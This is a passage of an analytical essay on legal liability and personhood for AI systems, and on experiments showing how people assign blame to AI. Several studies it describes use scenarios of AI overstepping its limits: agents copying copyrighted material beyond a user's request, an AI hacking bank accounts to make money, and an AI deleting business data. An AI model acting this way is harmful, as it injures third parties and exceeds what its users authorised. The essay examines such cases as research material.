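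Leibo and colleagues reject the sponsor solution because a sponsor may argue that they could not foresee what the agent did, or may die or disappear. Strict liability deals with that first defence, since it does not depend on fault. A sponsor's disappearance is a better reason to want an alternative, but Leibo and colleagues give no figures to support their expectation that such cases will be common.

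Brensing, an independent researcher, wants to use company law instead of inventing a new legal status. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets, sign contracts and face lawsuits. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would bear ultimate liability. Brensing is preparing a trial in Cyprus. Half the operating company's profits would go to research, legal work and political advocacy, including for the possible recognition of artificial entities.

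Brensing presents the holding company as the answer to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. If the delivery robot's operating company had $20,000, the holding company would owe the cyclist the other $80,000. But if the holding company had only $10,000, the cyclist would still lose $70,000 unless a court pierced the corporate veil and held the person in control liable, which courts seldom do. Requiring insurance would protect the cyclist better than adding a second company. The design is a modest form of AI personhood, because the company is the legal person and the AI system is something the company uses.

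Chesterman would not object to corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the ordinary rules for companies. But Chesterman objects to making the AI system itself a legal person, and thinks all states should refrain from doing so for now. A company is a group of people, and an investigator can trace its decisions back to them, whereas an AI system's decisions may be opaque even to its makers. Chesterman would rather require developers to keep their code traceable, oversee their systems strictly and set aside money for potential harm, but leaves the question of personhood open for a future machine that shows lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

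Mukherjee and Chang concentrate on proving human fault. In their example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three features of the system:

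- its pursuit of goals, as a stand-in for intent
- its ability to predict outcomes, as a stand-in for foresight
- its safety design, as a stand-in for reasonable care

The court would then map how each person's choices contributed to those features and divide the blame among developers, deployers and users.

This method suits cases like the Tempe crash, where the one-second delay before braking was evidence of how careful Uber had been, regardless of how one judges the software. It is less useful when a system learned something no reasonable developer would have anticipated, because tracing the causes in detail may then show that nobody was at fault. Compensating the victim would still require strict liability or insurance.

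The method also would not help against an agent whose owner has died or cannot be found. Money set aside before the agent starts work could still compensate its victims after the owner's death, whether or not the agent is a legal person. An owner who hides on purpose is harder to deal with, but electronic personhood would help little there either, since someone who avoids registering as an agent's owner is unlikely to register the agent as a person and give it money to pay damages.

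## Do people blame AI systems, and should that matter?

Lima and Cha predict that people may blame an AI system just for causing harm. This is a claim about psychology, and researchers have since tested it in surveys and experiments.

### How people assign blame

The prediction rests on Cushman's *Crime and punishment* (2008), a set of experiments on how people judge others. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she expects to, and whether she does. Some participants rated how wrong her behaviour was, and others rated how much blame she deserved.

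Across eight such stories, the character's expectations mattered most, explaining 62% of the variation in wrongness ratings and 50% in blame ratings. Whether harm occurred explained only 3% of the variation in wrongness ratings but 22% in blame ratings. People even placed slight blame on characters who neither wanted nor expected the harm they caused. Lima and Cha describe AI systems in much the same way, as causes of harm that do not understand what they do. Cushman's results therefore support their prediction, but only for a small amount of blame, and all the characters were human.

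Lima and Cha describe blame as a two-step process in which people first look for the cause of a harm and then examine that party's state of mind. Cushman considered this account and rejected it in favour of two separate processes that compete. In the experiment that best shows the difference, a runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival has a deadly allergy to them. The rival is unharmed in one version and dies in the other from an allergy to hazelnuts that happened to be in the salad.

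When the rival died, 34.5% of participants gave the would-be poisoner no punishment, compared with 19.5% when nobody was harmed. A repeat of the experiment found a larger difference. Cushman suggests that a death makes people look for its cause, and that once they identify the hazelnuts, they may not consider the poisoner's intent. If people always had to find a cause of harm before punishing anyone, they would also have excused the poisoner when there was no harm, but most punished the poisoner in that case.

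This is a problem for Lima and Cha's proposal. If people trace a harm to a machine and stop there, they may overlook a careless developer, just as some of Cushman's participants overlooked the poisoner.

### Punishing AI

The workshop paper cites a preprint of a survey on punishing AI, which Lima, Cha and colleagues published in 2021 as *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They recruited 3,315 US residents, each of whom read about an AI program, a robot or a human doing harm in medicine or war. Participants used four-point scales, from 0 to 3, to rate how responsible the offender was, how much punishment it deserved and how aware it was of its actions.

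| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

A demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results. So people wanted to punish machines that they thought barely knew what they were doing, though less than they wanted to punish humans. They disagreed widely, and a significant number did not want to punish the machine at all.

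The participants who judged machines also answered questions about what punishing one would require and achieve, on a scale from -2 to 2. Most opposed letting AI hold assets (average -0.96), which it would need to pay compensation. They also opposed giving it physical independence (-0.55), which Lima and colleagues treat as a precondition for criminal punishment. They doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution (-0.89) or deter it from future offences (-0.75), but they thought it could learn from its mistakes (0.55).

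These answers make it hard to say why people want to punish AI. The workshop paper's explanation was that humans are retributive, but most participants did not expect retribution to work. Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be the main motive, but participants who expected the machine to learn were no more inclined to punish it than the others.

People may also have motives they do not report. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe an earlier experiment in which a computer program divided money unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward so that the computer would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

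The survey led Lima and Cha to change their conclusion about the law. In 2020 they cited it as evidence that the public wanted to make AI liable, and noted in passing that people knew AI lacked the preconditions. In the 2021 version, Lima and colleagues focus on those missing preconditions. They conclude that legal personhood based on an AI system's ability to fulfil duties "does not seem a viable path" for regulating AI, unless AI gains assets or independence or the law adapts punishment to machines. They suggest starting instead from joint liability among everyone involved in deploying the system.

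### Do people blame AI as much as humans?

A second study in 2021 seemed to give AI a larger share of the blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, used real cases from Florida in which a computer program had estimated whether defendants would reoffend. In one experiment, 200 people judged an AI program or a human that advised judges on bail. In the other, 194 people judged an AI program or a human that made the decision. Every participant saw both kinds of case and rated eight notions of responsibility:

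- Humans scored higher on having the task, the duty to see it done, the authority and the necessary skills.
- Humans and AI scored about the same on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation.
- Participants wanted both humans and AI to justify their decisions, and gave this notion the highest ratings of all.

The study combined praise with blame as one notion, but people did not treat them alike. They praised human decision-makers more than AI ones.

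The finding of equal blame and the survey on punishment seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Lima and colleagues asked about blame and compensation, while punishment can also mean retribution or reform. The setting also matters. Whether a defendant reoffends depends on much more than the judge, and at least 21 US states pay nothing to people they have wrongly imprisoned. Participants gave blame and compensation the lowest ratings of the eight notions, even for humans, which left little room to rate the AI lower.

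The bail study still presented shared responsibility between AI and humans as a possible approach that fits public opinion. The punishment survey, published later that year, rejected only a legal version of that idea, so Lima and Cha seem to have changed their minds more about personhood than about blame.

### What makes people blame the machine?

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. In the first, an AI system rejects a job applicant. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classifies a patient with serious symptoms as not urgent, and in some versions the patient dies. The system gives no reason, an ordinary reason, or a discriminatory one, such as the patient being a woman.

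Discrimination increased blame on developers and, to a lesser extent, users, but had almost no effect on blame for the AI. The patient's death mainly increased blame on the hospital. How much people blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Participants whose explanations treated the AI as something one could blame blamed it about as much as its developer and user, while those who rejected the idea barely blamed it. This finding is partly circular, because participants were explaining ratings they had just given, and somebody who has blamed a machine is likely to write that it is to blame.

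In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what the AI decided for itself. In their main story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. In other versions, the user orders the hacking, or the human and the AI swap roles. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who hacked | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
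|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money | Human | AI | 50 | 74 |
| Make money by hacking | Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | AI | Human | 26 | 94 |
| Make money by hacking | AI | Human | 57 | 87 |

The AI's high score in the first row supports Lima and Cha's prediction, but the second row casts doubt on their explanation. The AI carried out the hacking in both cases, yet people blamed it much less when it was following orders. They did not excuse a human in the same way. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an instruction.

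Participants also thought that an AI that chose to hack could foresee the result better than the user could. So people seem to judge an AI by whether it chose and foresaw the harm, rather than blaming it as a mindless cause. Philosophers use similar criteria, but most are less willing to conclude that an AI meets them.

### Who should pay?

In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues asked 572 people how much developers and users should pay in damages in 37 varied scenarios. Participants expected both to pay, and developers to pay more. Lima and Cha concluded in a handbook chapter, *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* (2025), that legal personhood for AI may conflict with the policies people prefer, and that people expect developers to bear the largest share of liability in most cases.

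The damages study divided payment only between developers and users. To see what happens when people can also blame the AI, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. Each participant judged two cases from a set of four, which included a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

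Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a comprehension check, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so most often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. Whether they faulted the AI had little to do with how much they thought of everyday AI systems as having minds.

Two participants gave the same first answer in a case about a leaked manuscript, then changed it in different ways. The last column applies their answers to a $100,000 loss, assuming a court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's share of fault, the deployer and the user each pay their own share, and the AI cannot pay.

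| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both participants' first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $75,000 |
| If the deployer took on the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| One participant's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| The other participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user, and they measure it in two ways. For the first, they assume that the deployer should take on the whole share. The participant in the third row gave the deployer only 7 of the AI's 15 points, so 8 points leaked. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had given the AI some fault.

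The second measure allows for people who simply scale up everyone else's share. The deployer's 40% was 40 of the 85 points not given to the AI, and 40/85 is 47%, exactly what the participant in the third row chose. This answer therefore shows no leakage on the second measure. The answer in the fourth row shows leakage on both, because the victim and the user gained more than their proportional shares while the deployer's share fell. Such answers made up 26 of 95, or 27%. (The count excludes two answers that had given the AI all the fault, which left nothing to scale up.)

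The lower figure is better evidence that people treat victims and users harshly, because the higher one depends on a debatable view of deployers' obligations. Even the lower figure may include people who simply changed their minds when they reread the case.

A difference in how blame was measured may explain why this result seems to conflict with the 2023 studies, in which Lima and colleagues found that blaming the AI did not shift blame away from developers. People who thought the machine could be to blame in fact blamed developers slightly more. Participants in those studies rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the AI without blaming anyone else less, whereas jurors have to divide a fixed total. The 2023 evidence was also less clear for users. In the hospital cases, people who explained their rating of the AI without mentioning its developer or user blamed the AI more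 and the user slightly less.

Carro and Lagnado also had participants rate each party separately. When they added a negligent developer to the story of the user who asked only for money, participants blamed the user less but the AI about as much as before. In that experiment, blame shifted from the user to the developer, and the AI's involvement did not shield the developer from it.

As with the delivery robot, making the AI legally liable does little for the victim if the AI cannot pay. In the manuscript case, the victim would receive only $75,000. If the deployer had to cover the AI's share, as an employer does for an employee, the victim would receive $90,000. Alternatively, Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting the victim claim full compensation from anyone who deployed or used the AI without reasonable care.

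### Is public blame a reason to hold AI responsible?

People's willingness to blame AI does not show that AI deserves blame, so it can at most give lawmakers a practical reason to respond to the wish for punishment.

The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld replies that people can restrain their retributive intuitions, so the law need not satisfy them. The punishment survey offers some evidence for this. People who doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution wanted less punishment, and Lima and colleagues suggest that explaining these limits might reduce the desire to punish machines. But they found only a correlation, and beliefs about AI may be hard to change. In the last of the 2023 studies, telling participants that the hospital's AI had learned its own rules barely changed how much control they thought the developer had.

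Sætra argues that a conflict between public intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises legal or political institutions. None of these experiments measured whether people lose trust in courts that refuse to punish AI. Lima and colleagues mention that people vandalised self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian. This vandalism is closer to the scapegoating Danaher feared than to a threat to the legal system.

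Lima and colleagues make a more modest case for consulting the public. People live with the consequences of AI systems, and they may not recognise a law that departs too far from their own ideas of responsibility. Surveys can warn regulators of such conflicts. Lima and colleagues do not want lawmakers simply to adopt public opinion, because they accept that it contains harmful and irrational biases. Ungless and colleagues add that punishing a developer in place of the AI may leave victims unsatisfied, and that ignoring what the public believes may make the law seem less legitimate. But they say researchers know very little about what would satisfy victims.

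This is a good argument for asking people what they think but a weak one for holding AI responsible, because the public's other answers conflict with doing so. Most people do not want AI to own anything, they expect developers to pay the most, and nearly two-thirds of the mock jurors assigned the AI no fault. Lawmakers who took all these views into account would make companies pay. Lima and colleagues ask whether punishing a system's manufacturer would reduce people's desire to punish the system, but did not test this. If it does, lawmakers could satisfy the public without holding the AI responsible.
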